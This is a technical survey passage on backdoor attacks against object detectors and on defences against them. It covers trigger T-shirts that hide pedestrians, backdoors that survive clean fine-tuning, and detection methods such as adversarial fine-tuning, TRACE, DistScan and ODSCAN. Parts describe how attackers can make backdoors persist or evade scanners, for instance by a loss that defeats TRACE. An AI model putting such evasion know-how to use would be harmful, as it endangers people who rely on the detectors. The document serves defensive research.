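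Qian and colleagues moved their attack from the virtual to the physical world by printing the face on a T-shirt and filming nine videos with a phone, in a corridor and on a rooftop, in sun and in rain. A clean YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 1% to 5% of cases. The ordinary backdoor raised this to only 3% to 22%, and to no more than 6% on the rooftop. With malicious adversarial training, the range was 36% to 78%, and the highest figure came from a video in the rain.

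The improvement may not come from the noise alone, because Qian and colleagues also scaled the pasted face to each person. In tests on COCO images, scaling gave an ASR of 86%, compared with 31% to 50% for faces of a fixed size. Their baseline was Chan and colleagues' older attack, which Qian and colleagues describe as using a fixed size. If the videos used the same baseline, that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of scaling.

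Even after the noise training, heavy motion blur on COCO images reduced the attack success rate from 83% to 34%, and the heaviest blur reduced it to 15%. A detailed printed face would therefore be a worse trigger than a plain coloured square when the camera is in a moving car.

Qian and colleagues also tested YOLOv5 with five backbones, ranging from the small MobileNetV3 to ResNet-50, in one of the few comparisons that vary a single part of a detector. With a pasted face scaled to the person, the ASR was between 84% and 87% for all five. The choice of backbone therefore seems to have little effect on how readily YOLOv5 learns this trigger, but they did not repeat the comparison with the real shirt.

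Even their best video result is well below the 98% that Ma and colleagues reached on YOLOv3 after training on photographs of people wearing the real trigger shirt. The shirts and scenes differed, but an attacker who can photograph the trigger in advance probably has less need to simulate how it will look on camera.

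## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data

How much of a backdoored detector changes during fine-tuning depends on why the user does it:

- To adapt the detector to a new dataset, a user typically trains on thousands of images. If the classes differ, the final layer has to change too.
- To add classes that the detector doesn't know, such as "elephant", a user keeps the old classes and gives the final layer more outputs.
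- To remove a suspected backdoor, a defender fine-tunes on a few dozen or a few hundred trusted images and leaves the classes as they are.

### Why clean images barely affect the backdoor

Consider a very simple detector whose "person" score depends on two features. One, a, measures how much an object looks like a person, and the other, t, measures how clearly the trigger T-shirt is visible:

score = σ(4a − 7t − 1)

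σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. An ordinary pedestrian has a = 1 and t = 0, which gives a score of σ(3) ≈ 0.95. If the pedestrian wears the trigger shirt, t becomes 1, the score drops to σ(−4) ≈ 0.02, and the pedestrian disappears from the output.

Removing the backdoor means moving the weight of −7 back towards zero. Under binary cross-entropy, the gradient on that weight is the error in the score multiplied by t. The error on a clean pedestrian is 0.05, but t is 0, so the gradient is zero however many clean pedestrians the detector is trained on. A correctly labelled photograph of the trigger shirt would give a gradient of about 0.98.

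Features in a real network overlap, so an ordinary blue jacket might produce t = 0.02. The gradient is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, about a thousandth of what the trigger would give. Focal loss, which FCOS and DINO use, reduces the gradient further. At a correct score of 0.95, its gradient is less than a hundredth of binary cross-entropy's, though optimisers that rescale each weight's updates can offset some of this difference.

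Many training recipes also include weight decay, which slowly pulls every weight towards zero, whether or not the images activate it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, 10,000 updates would shrink the −7 weight by only about 1%.

Dunnett and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theoretical analysis of BadDet+, that an object's features are the sum of a clean part and a trigger part that averages zero on clean images. They use it to explain why the backdoor hardly affects clean accuracy. The same assumption implies that training on clean images should hardly affect the backdoor, so the property that makes it hard to notice should also make it hard to remove by accident. The separation can't be complete in practice, since BadDet+ lowered DINO's clean mAP on COCO by about 6 points.

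Some direct evidence comes from image classifiers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that the channels (individual feature maps) behind conventional backdoors contribute very little on clean images. The paper also trained new "student" networks to imitate backdoored classifiers on clean images. The attack success rate (ASR) was nearly perfect in the original classifiers but almost zero in the students. Because the backdoor channels contribute so little on clean images, training on those images does not pass the backdoor to a new network and does little to erase it from the original.

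### What can weaken it anyway

Fine-tuning can still damage a backdoor indirectly. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on pretrained vision encoders, notes that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor by overwriting the features it relies on. When the early layers adjust to new images, the same shirt may produce t = 0.6 instead of 1, even though none of those images directly trains the model to lower t. The amount of damage depends on which weights change and by how much.

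Fine-tuning doesn't change frozen layers, so any part of the backdoor in them stays in place. *Poison-then-Hide* describes an earlier attack, Latent Backdoor, that relies on this by hiding the backdoor in encoder layers the user is likely to freeze. Later layers could still learn to ignore the trigger, as they do in adversarial fine-tuning, but clean images do little to teach them this because they don't contain the trigger.

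Replacing the final layer discards its weights, including the −7 in the example. A disappearance backdoor then survives only if earlier layers make the wearer look less like a person. A misclassification backdoor survives only if those layers make the object look enough like the attacker's class that a new final layer trained on clean images gives it that label.

A higher learning rate or more epochs let the weights move farther, but each increase may weaken the backdoor less than the last. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a study of an attack on a robot-control model, clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps, and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot also became slightly worse at its ordinary tasks, so part of the decline was probably due to general damage to the model.

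An attacker who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it. *Poison-then-Hide* reviews one attack that aligns the gradients of the clean and malicious tasks, and another that optimises the weights so that the backdoor becomes active only after fine-tuning. The attacks in the detector experiments described below did not prepare for fine-tuning, so an attacker who does might do better.

### From COCO to PASCAL VOC

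In 2017, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoor in their street-sign network partly survived retraining. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 models on poisoned COCO images, then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images with a smaller learning rate. The target class was always "person". The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, measured on COCO before fine-tuning and on VOC afterwards.

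| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Misclassification, one trigger per object | 62.8 | 18.1 | 59.4 | 17.6 |
| Misclassification, one trigger per image | 47.4 | 13.9 | 48.5 | 14.5 |
| Disappearance | 80.0 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 50.9 |

How much of the backdoor survived depended far more on the type of attack than on the detector. The generation attack's effect hardly changed, the disappearance attack lost some of its effect, and both misclassification attacks lost about 70% of theirs. The disappearance attack survived better than the misclassification attacks even though Chan and colleagues fine-tuned its models on a larger clean set (VOC 2007 and 2012 combined) than they used for the other attacks (VOC 2007 only).

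Their explanation is that the same class can look different in the two datasets. VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5% of televisions as people, but 38% of cars. The difference between the datasets probably explains part of the loss, though even the figure for cars is well below the average of about 60% before fine-tuning.

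The generation results suggest that an object's own features also matter. After fine-tuning, the trigger still produced a false "person" on an empty background more than 90% of the time, so the detector still associated the trigger with that class. On a car, the trigger also has to override the car's features, which clean training had just reinforced. The comparison isn't exact, because each attack used a separately trained model and a different trigger size.

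ASR also understates how much of the misclassification backdoor survived. With a single trigger in the corner of each image, the fine-tuned Faster R-CNN gave the attacker's label to only 14% of objects. Yet its mAP against the true labels fell from 75.6 on clean images to 47.7 on images with the trigger, and YOLOv3's fell from 81.2 to 44.6. A patch of 49 × 49 pixels in one corner can't cover enough objects to cause these drops, so the trigger evidently still disrupted many detections, even when it no longer produced a confident "person".

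Which detector's disappearance backdoor survived fine-tuning better depends on the measure. After fine-tuning, the trigger hid more people from Faster R-CNN than from YOLOv3 (63% against 51%), but YOLOv3 kept more of its original ASR (89% against 79%). The retained shares are approximate because the tests before and after fine-tuning used different photographs.

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tested Align, their attack that scatters triggers across the background and leaves every label correct. They trained a detector on poisoned COCO images, then fine-tuned it on 21,000 clean images from VOC and COCO's validation set. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 100% for generation and above 90% for disappearance. They don't name the detector, but it was probably YOLOv3, the only one of their four whose disappearance ASR exceeded 90% in the main tests. The result is therefore little evidence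 about DETR, where the attack reached only 51% before any fine-tuning.

Align's disappearance attack may survive fine-tuning well because it doesn't depend on any class. The detector has learned to classify a particular noise pattern as background. Clean photographs contain plenty of background but never that pattern, so they don't contradict what the detector learned.

### Adding elephants and stop signs

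Ma and colleagues tested the second situation with the CenterNet model that missed people wearing the blue bear T-shirt. They imagined a user who downloads this detector, which detects the 20 VOC classes, and wants to add "elephant" and "stop sign".

The researchers added COCO images to the VOC training set, with 300 for each existing class, 89 for elephants and 69 for stop signs. The final layer had to change size, so it presumably started with new weights. They froze the reusable layers for the first 50 epochs, then trained the whole network for another 50. With about 20,000 images in batches of eight, the second phase alone comes to roughly 126,000 updates.

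After fine-tuning, the average attack success rate (ASR) over the 16 videos fell from 98.95% to 78.54%. The detector kept its accuracy on almost all of the original classes, so the user would get a working detector that still missed the wearer in most frames. The table groups the results by scene.

| Setting (number of videos) | Distance, metres | ASR before, per cent | ASR after, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
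| Indoors (3) | 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving camera (1) | 0 to 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Corridor (1) | 0 to 5 | 91.4 | 67.7 |
| Open outdoor areas (5) | 0 to 7 | 98.4 | 70.8 |
| Car park entrance (3) | 0 to 8 | 100 | 77.8 |
| Basketball court (3) | 1 to 10 | 100 | 67.1 |

The attack's success rate did not fall in the four videos shot within 2 metres. In the other 12, the average fell from 98.6% to 71.4%. Distance explains this drop better than being outdoors does, because the rate fell about as much in the corridor video as in the outdoor ones. Poor light can't be the main cause either, since the indoor videos were dim and the attack still worked in every frame.

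The two-feature example suggests why distance would matter. Suppose the bear gives t = 1 at close range and 0.65 farther away, where it is smaller and less clear. Before fine-tuning, the wearer's score is 0.02 at close range and 0.18 farther away, so a detector that reports scores above 0.5 misses the wearer at both distances. If fine-tuning weakens the trigger's weight from −7 to −4.2, the scores rise to 0.23 and 0.57, and the detector still misses the wearer at close range but detects them farther away. ASR can therefore stay at 100% even when the backdoor has weakened, because it doesn't measure how far the score is below the threshold.

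The ASR after fine-tuning varied from 53% to 81% among the open outdoor videos, which all had the same range of distances, so distance isn't the only factor. It was lowest in video 9, where the wearer turned up to 90° from the camera. At the car park entrance, the ASR was still 95% in video 11 but fell to about 70% in videos 12 and 13. Results for each frame, with the measured distance and angle, would help separate these effects.

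The experiment also suggests that the backdoor was in the earlier layers. If the final layer did start with new weights and learned only from clean images, its training would not have taught it to treat the bear as evidence against a person. Since the detector still missed the wearer in most frames, the earlier layers must already have been producing weaker evidence of a person. Freezing those layers during the first phase would have preserved this effect while the new layer adapted to them.

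Ma and colleagues ran this test only on CenterNet. They could have repeated it on their YOLO models and both versions of Faster R-CNN. The version in which the attacker controlled training would have been especially informative because the attack deliberately changed the backbone.

### Fifty or a hundred clean images

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence on FCOS, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and DINO detectors with traffic-sign backdoors. They fine-tuned the detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training set, and repeated each test ten times with different randomly chosen images.

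They tried ordinary fine-tuning and a variant called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which changes each update:

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖)

Here w stands for the weights, η is the learning rate and L is the loss. SAM first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Training then favours solutions where small changes in the weights raise the loss only a little. SAM could help against a backdoor if the temporary move makes clean images activate some of the trigger's features. If clean images still don't activate them, the gradient on the trigger's weight remains zero.

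Neither method reliably removed the BadDet+ disappearance backdoor. In most cases the ASR stayed above 40% on all four detectors, even with 100 images. However, 40% is a low threshold for survival, because these attacks started with ASRs between 84% and 98%, depending on the detector and the trigger's position. A backdoor whose ASR fell from 95% to 45% would count as surviving, even though the detector would then find more than half of the triggered signs.

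For misclassification, Dunnett and colleagues found that plain relabelling was generally more robust than BadDet+, except on FCOS, where BadDet+ was more robust. The only combination they no longer considered a significant threat was relabelling on FCOS after SAM.

This exception probably arose because the attack was weak to begin with. Before any defence, FCOS still output the correct label on a third of relabelled signs with fixed triggers and on 67% with random ones, compared with at most about 14% for YOLOv5 and DINO. Faster R-CNN fits this explanation less well, because it output the correct label even more often than FCOS, although it also output the false label on at least 94% of signs.

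Differences in training history may explain why plain relabelling often outlasted BadDet+, the stronger attack. The BadDet+ models started from a fully trained clean sign detector, while the relabelling models learned the signs and the backdoor together, starting from COCO weights where these were available. BadDet+ may have left the weights closer to those of a clean sign detector, so that a little clean training could undo the backdoor. Implanting both backdoors from the same starting weights would test this.

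The group's follow-up paper, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, used the two methods as baselines, with 100 clean images for signs and 500 for VOC. The table gives medians across three detectors (FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO) and both types of attack. The last column compares clean mAP before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Method | ASR after, per cent | Clean mAP, per cent of original |
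|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| VOC | SAM | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Signs | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.2 | 105.3 |
| Signs | SAM | 65.3 | 93.1 |

The backdoors survived fine-tuning better on VOC than on signs, even with five times as many clean images. The dataset itself may not be the reason, because the triggers were always in the centre of the object on VOC but in random positions on signs, where the attacks tend to start out weaker. On signs, ordinary fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 5% but left most of the backdoor in place, so a user who judged the repair by clean accuracy would wrongly think it had worked.

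*Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* supports the same conclusion with an older test on Faster R-CNN. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean test images left mAP on triggered images below 15, compared with 10.6 before fine-tuning and 35.2 for a clean detector. Zhang and Liang's plain fine-tuning of Faster R-CNN reached almost the same mAP. Both results use mAP, which stray boxes can also lower.

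### Do any of the families keep a backdoor longer?

These results don't support ranking the three detector types by how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Only Chan et al. and Dunnett et al. fine-tuned one-stage and two-stage detectors under the same attack. In the first study, the order of the detectors under the disappearance attack changes depending on whether one compares the final ASR or the share of the original ASR that survived. In the second, the disappearance backdoor survived on all four detectors, and the clearest difference involved FCOS, a one-stage detector like YOLOv5. The evidence on transformer detectors comes almost entirely from DINO on signs and VOC.

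Fine-tuning every detector with the same nominal recipe can still mislead. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned with the settings from their original sign training, which ran for 50 epochs. Their timing tests used batches of two images for FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO, and 16 for YOLOv5. If the fine-tuning used the same batch sizes, 100 clean images would give the first three detectors 2,500 updates each and YOLOv5 only 350. Learning rates also vary. For adversarial fine-tuning, the follow-up paper used 0.001 for FCOS and 0.000025 for YOLOv5. A backdoor could appear to persist in YOLOv5 only because fine-tuning changed the model's weights less.

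A fair comparison of detectors would start with backdoors of equal strength. The researcher should match both the attack success rate (ASR) and how far the trigger pushes scores below the reporting threshold, because detectors with ASRs near 100% can still differ in the second measure. The researcher would then fine-tune each detector on the same clean images, freezing the same parts and replacing the final layer in either all of the detectors or none.

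Plotting ASR against accuracy on the new data during fine-tuning would make it possible to compare detectors where they have learned the new task equally well. Matching their learning rates wouldn't make the training equal, because designs and optimisers respond differently to the same rate. A clean copy of each detector should go through the same training, to show how many objects it misses without a backdoor. The tests before and after fine-tuning should use the same triggered images.

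The researcher should also train several backdoored copies of each detector. Dunnett and colleagues vary the clean images across their ten runs, which shows how much the result depends on the images the defender happens to have, but not how much it varies between backdoored models with the same design.

Another useful comparison would add a few correctly labelled images containing the trigger to the clean set. If the backdoor then disappeared quickly in every detector, that would suggest it survives clean fine-tuning mainly because clean images provide no gradient against it. If it disappeared from YOLOv5 but not from DINO, for example, that would be much better evidence that the designs differ than any result so far.

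## Detection and repair methods for each kind of detector

Fine-tuning on a few correctly labelled photographs of the trigger could help correct a backdoor, but a user who has just downloaded a detector doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Adversarial fine-tuning instead computes image noise to use in place of the trigger. Other defences leave the detector unchanged and test whether it contains a backdoor, or whether a particular image contains a trigger. Several of these depend on how the detector produces its boxes, so a defence that works on YOLOv5 may need changes for DINO.

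### Noise that stands in for the trigger

Adversarial fine-tuning comes from work on image classifiers. The defender searches for a small change to a clean image that makes the classifier fail, then trains the classifier to label the changed image correctly. In May 2026, Dunnett and colleagues adapted the method to object detectors in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*.

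The earlier two-feature detector, which scored a person as σ(4a − 7t − 1) from their appearance a and the trigger's visibility t, shows why this might work. Suppose noise on an ordinary pedestrian raises t from 0 to 0.8. The score drops to σ(−2.6) ≈ 0.07, and because the label is still "person", the gradient on the trigger's weight is 0.93 × 0.8 ≈ 0.74. If the noise hides the pedestrian by lowering a instead, t stays at 0 and training on the image doesn't change the trigger's weight. The method therefore works only if the noise tends to exploit the backdoor.

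Each round of the repair has four steps:

1. Choose one labelled object in a clean image. The stricter version considers only objects that the detector already finds correctly, and favours those with high scores.
2. Find the predictions that match this object. DINO's Hungarian matching usually gives one, while FCOS and YOLOv5 can give several.
3. Search for noise inside the object's box that makes those predictions wrong. The search takes 30 steps and changes each pixel by at most 8/255.
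4. Train on the clean and noisy images together, with an extra loss on the matched predictions alone.

In practice, the researchers replaced DINO's matching with the overlap rule described earlier, so several of its queries can match the object too.

### The loss terms

For a matched prediction, let s₁ be the score for the correct class, s₂ the highest score for any other class, and τ the threshold for reporting a box. The losses use softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that rises with x.

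The defender doesn't know whether the backdoor mislabels objects or hides them, so the noise search combines a loss for each error:

misclassification = softplus(τ − s₂)

disappearance = softplus(max(s₁, s₂) − τ)

The search uses two losses. Minimising the first raises a wrong class above the threshold, and minimising the second pushes every class below it. A softmax gives more weight to the lower loss, and a further penalty favours one strong wrong class over many weak ones. A simpler version of the search maximises the ordinary classification loss of the matched predictions.

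With these formulas and a threshold of 0.5, each loss always gets between 38% and 62% of the weight, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and the two losses never differ by more than 0.5. This contradicts the paper's claim that the weighting becomes nearly all-or-nothing when one error is clearly easier to cause. Once a wrong class has the highest score, one loss pushes that score up while the other pushes it down.

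The repair then minimises

L = L(clean) + L(noisy) + λ · mean[softplus(τ − s₁) + softplus(s₂ − τ)]

where L(clean) and L(noisy) are the detector's usual losses on the two images and the mean covers the matched predictions. The first softplus restores the correct class. The second lowers the wrong one, which matters because a detector could otherwise learn to report both. The best value of λ was 0.1 for FCOS and DINO and 0.01 for YOLOv5.

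Adding this loss to the stricter version cut the median attack success rate (ASR) from 49% to 16% on PASCAL VOC and from 18% to 4% on traffic signs. It also reduced the original clean mAP by about 7 percentage points on each dataset.

### How much of the backdoor remains

Before any repair, BadDet+ made these three detectors miss 84% to 92% of signs with randomly placed triggers. With fixed triggers, it made them mislabel at least 92% of signs.

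The next table gives medians after repair with 500 clean images for VOC and 100 for signs. The medians combine results from FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, so they cannot be used to rank the three detectors.

| Dataset | Noise search | Misclassification ASR, per cent | Misclassification TDR, per cent | Disappearance ASR, per cent | Clean mAP, per cent of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Both errors, well-detected objects | 12.6 | 67.6 | 37.9 | 90.0 |
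| VOC | Highest loss, random objects | 22.5 | 63.0 | 37.8 | 98.2 |
| Signs | Both errors, well-detected objects | 1.4 | 86.1 | 25.1 | 90.5 |
| Signs | Highest loss, random objects | 2.0 | 91.6 | 10.0 | 99.4 |

Either version does far better than ordinary or sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which left most of the backdoor in place.

The method is least effective against disappearance attacks, especially on VOC. The paper's headline medians of 16% and 4% don't reflect this weakness because two of the three attacks tested were misclassification attacks. Even when the repair removes the false label, the detector often fails to recover the right one. On VOC, about a third of the triggered objects still had no correct label after the misclassification repair.

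Dunnett and colleagues recommend the version in the first and third rows as the most reliable when the attack is unknown. On signs, the simpler search seems better. It left less than half as many signs hidden as the recommended version did and kept almost all of the clean accuracy, while its misclassification ASR was less than a point higher. The recommended version has a clearer advantage on VOC, but only against misclassification.

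Some of the remaining disappearances may be ordinary misses. On FCOS, raising λ eventually increased the disappearance ASR, because the detector lost so much general accuracy that it missed objects regardless of the trigger. Running the same repair on a clean detector would show how many misses the repair causes.

The best setting also differed among the three designs. FCOS and YOLOv5 did better when the researchers computed all the noise on the original backdoored model. When they used the partly repaired model instead, the noise drifted away from the backdoor and the model lost some of its early repair. DINO did better with the partly repaired model, though the researchers could only guess why. A defender with a new detector would have to choose between these settings without a known trigger to test them on.

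With only 125 clean images, the recommended version still had a median ASR of 27% on VOC, and 11% on signs with 25 images. The method also worked on COCO with 1,000 clean images, where the median ASR for FCOS and DINO stayed below 33%. The researchers found COCO harder because the detectors are less accurate there, so the noise more often exploits an ordinary weakness. Recovery of the correct class varied more on photographs of signs with real triggers than with pasted triggers.

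The computing time is modest for a one-off repair. At the speeds in the paper's timing tests on one H100 graphics processor, 30 passes over 500 images would take about an hour for YOLOv5 and two and a half hours for DINO.

The experiments included no two-stage detector. In principle, a defender could apply the extra loss to Faster R-CNN's second stage, but a backdoor that stops the region proposal network from proposing the object might need a separate loss on that network. Zhang and Liang's module reset is designed for two-stage detectors, but it requires triggered images. Adversarial fine-tuning also puts noise only inside an object's box, so it can't directly imitate a trigger in the corner of the image, and it doesn't address attacks that make the detector report nonexistent objects in the background.

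### Why pruning does not carry over

Pruning tries to remove a backdoor by deleting parts of the network rather than retraining it. Fine-pruning, a standard method for classifiers, removes the convolutional channels that are least active on clean images, on the assumption that some of them respond mainly to the trigger. It can then fine-tune the remaining network.

Each convolutional channel is the output of one filter across the whole image, so a defender can delete a channel and leave the others in that layer intact. A transformer has no equally natural unit to remove. Its layers add their outputs to a shared vector for each image position or object query, and deleting one entry of that vector affects every later layer. A trigger may also act through the attention weights, which the network recomputes for each image. The same attention head could help to separate two pedestrians in one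 photograph and carry the trigger's signal in another. Dunnett and colleagues describe how to prune attention effectively as an open problem. A defender can still prune DINO's convolutional backbone, but this leaves its encoder and decoder unchanged.

Pruning also failed on the convolutional detectors, so attention isn't the only reason it fails. The misclassification ASR fell below 50% only after pruning removed more than 50% of YOLOv5, 60% of DINO or 70% of FCOS. By then clean accuracy had collapsed, and the correct labels still didn't return. Against disappearance attacks, more pruning steadily raised the ASR, as expected if the damaged detector misses more objects with or without a trigger.

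### TRACE, which tests each image

Someone who uses a detector through an online service can't change its weights, but can check each incoming image for a trigger with TRACE, the method in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*. TRACE needs only the detector's final boxes and scores, so it doesn't depend on anchors, proposals or queries.

TRACE looks for triggers that create false objects or labels by faintly blending the image with about 30 different backgrounds and measuring how much each object's score varies. A clean object's score depends partly on its surroundings, so a car's score may fall when the background is a volcano. A trigger that the detector has learned to call "person" tends to keep the same high score on every background. Stop signs and other very uniform objects also have unusually stable scores, so TRACE compares each suspicious object with a reference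 picture of its class and ignores close matches.

The background test can't find a disappearance trigger, because the hidden object has no score to measure. To find these triggers, TRACE pastes a small stop sign at many positions in the image, over about 50 runs of the detector. On a clean image, the sign keeps a high score almost everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, its score drops sharply, but it recovers when the sign covers the trigger, and the hidden object may also reappear. TRACE treats an image as suspicious if the background test gives unusually stable scores or the stop-sign test gives unusually unstable ones.

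The researchers tested seven attacks on COCO with all three detector types. The table gives the AUROC for telling triggered images from clean ones under three of the attacks, and the average over all seven.

| Attack | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object at the trigger | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Disappearance | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Two ordinary objects as the trigger | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
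| Average of seven attacks | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The average F1 score was 0.88 for YOLOv5, 0.84 for Faster R-CNN and 0.80 for DETR, while the best competing method averaged about 0.67 on each. F1 combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

The gap between the detectors may come more from tuning than from design. Most of the examples used to develop TRACE come from YOLO. The paper's supplementary material shows that a trigger's score is also very stable on Faster R-CNN and DETR, so the background test should suit them too. Tuning the settings separately for each detector would show whether the gap closes.

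Ordinary objects used as triggers are harder to detect because objects such as a person and an umbrella also appear together in clean images. TRACE's test set contained only backdoors with an attack success rate above 90%, so its scores may not apply to weaker ones.

An attacker who knows about TRACE and controls training can add a loss that makes triggered images behave like clean ones. In the paper's tests of disappearance attacks, one strength of this loss lowered TRACE's AUROC to 0.58, close to chance, while the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. The paper concludes that this approach fails because it weakens the backdoor, but many attackers would accept a 75% success rate.

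TRACE is also slow for video. At about 80 runs per image, checking every frame from a camera at 30 frames per second would take 2,400 runs a second. It is more practical for checking single photographs or a sample of frames.

### Counting classes before filtering

Wang and colleagues inspect the detector once, before deployment, and need no triggered images. Their method, DistScan, is based on the idea that a clean detector's candidate boxes reflect how common each class was in its training data, and that backdoor training disturbs these proportions even when no trigger is present.

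The defender runs the detector on clean images and collects its candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeping those that score at least 0.0005. The share of boxes in each class gives a distribution B, which the defender compares with the training frequencies R:

JS(B, R) = ½ KL(B ‖ M) + ½ KL(R ‖ M), where M = (B + R) / 2

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the training labels were 60% people, 30% cars and 10% potted plants. A clean detector might produce candidates in the proportions 58%, 31% and 11%, which gives a divergence of about 0.0002. If a backdoor has made the detector more likely to predict "potted plant", and the proportions are 45%, 25% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.03.

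The main tests covered 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models and three attacks that affect the whole scene. DistScan correctly classified 98% of the YOLOv5 models and 96% of the Faster R-CNN models. These accuracies again use the threshold that worked best on the tested models, so the AUROC, which ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, is a fairer measure.

YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN needed different test images. YOLOv5 trains its classifier on full photographs, and these worked best for it. Faster R-CNN's second stage trains on features from individual proposals, so Wang and colleagues used cropped pictures of single objects. When they used full photographs instead, accuracy on VOC fell from 96% to 68%.

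Results on Faster R-CNN also depended heavily on the score cut-off. Without a cut-off, the method failed completely, because this detector produces the same number of candidates for every class before filtering. On COCO, doubling the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95% to 68%, although the same change made no difference on VOC. A defender with a different version of Faster R-CNN might therefore need a set of known clean and backdoored models to find a cut-off that works.

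An additional test on VOC, with 360 more models, covered YOLOv8, DETR and attacks on individual objects. The mean AUROC was 0.87, but it combines new detectors with new attacks, so we can't tell from it which of them caused the lower score. DETR has no NMS, so its candidates are presumably just its query outputs.

DistScan also depends on accurate class counts for the training data. A dishonest supplier who provides both the model and the counts could alter the counts to match the backdoored detector. DistScan would probably have more trouble with a backdoor learned from a few hundred unlabelled people in T-shirts, which need not change the overall class proportions much.

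### Reconstructing the trigger

Earlier scanners tried to recover the trigger. They used clean images and the detector's gradients to search for a small patch that reliably made the detector miss objects of one class or label them as another. If they found such a patch, they classified the detector as backdoored.

*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the usual trigger search for classifiers fails on detectors because the trigger affects only some of the boxes. In one model with 84 candidate boxes around an object, the real trigger changed the class of about 10. In a disappearance example, 85% of the nearby boxes already counted as background, so the average loss was low even when the patch didn't make the object disappear. Django gives more weight to boxes that are close to changing class.

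The tests used SSD (an early one-stage detector), Faster R-CNN and DETR. On synthetic traffic signs, the AUROC was 0.92 for SSD, 0.88 for Faster R-CNN and 0.92 for DETR. The tests included only 24 backdoored models across the three designs, so the small gap is weak evidence that Faster R-CNN is harder to scan.

To avoid searching every pair of victim and target classes, Django first shortlists suspicious pairs. The shortlist reliably included the right pair with fewer than 100 entries for SSD and DETR, but it needed about 200 for Faster R-CNN. Shen and colleagues suggest that two-stage training makes the backdoor's signal less prominent.

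In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) extended the search to triggers that create false objects or move boxes. They reduced the computation by assuming that a trigger mainly affects nearby objects and by testing only the five most suspicious class pairs. TrojAI, a competition run by a US intelligence research agency, has had two rounds on object detection. ODSCAN came second in the earlier round and first in the later one, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.76 for the runner-up.

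Both scanners look for an attack on one victim class, such as a patch that makes the detector label stop signs as speed limit signs. Later attacks, including BadDet+ and Morph, affect objects of any class. Dunnett and colleagues think this breaks the scanners' assumption, but it may not be enough to defeat them, because a trigger that works on every class also works on whichever class the scanner tests. Django reached an AUROC of at least 0.8 on two more advanced types of attack, including the one from Chan and colleagues.

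ODSCAN missed all 216 backdoored models in the 2026 tests of scene-level attacks, which violated several of its assumptions. The attacks had no single victim class, the trigger didn't have to be near the object, and some triggers were chessboard patterns, while ODSCAN searches for patches of one colour. In the additional tests, which also included attacks on individual objects, its mean AUROC was 0.58.

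The table lists the detectors on which researchers have tested each method, what the defender must have, and the main result.

| Method | Detectors tested | What the defender needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | One-stage (FCOS, YOLOv5), transformer (DINO) | Model weights and 25 to 1,000 clean labelled images | Cuts misclassification ASR to 13% on VOC and 1% on signs; disappearance ASR stays at 38% and 25% |
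| TRACE | One-stage (YOLOv5), two-stage (Faster R-CNN), transformer (DETR) | Final boxes and scores, public background and object pictures, about 80 runs per image | Average AUROC on COCO of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.82 |
| DistScan | One-stage (YOLOv5, YOLOv8), two-stage (Faster R-CNN), transformer (DETR) | Candidate boxes, clean images and training class counts | AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 in the main tests; mean of 0.87 in the additional ones |
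| Django | One-stage (SSD), two-stage (Faster R-CNN), transformer (DETR) | Model weights and 10 clean images per class | AUROC on signs of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.92 |
| ODSCAN | Four designs, including SSD and Faster R-CNN | Model weights and about 20 clean images per class | AUROC of 0.93 in the later TrojAI round; missed every scene-level backdoor in 2026 |
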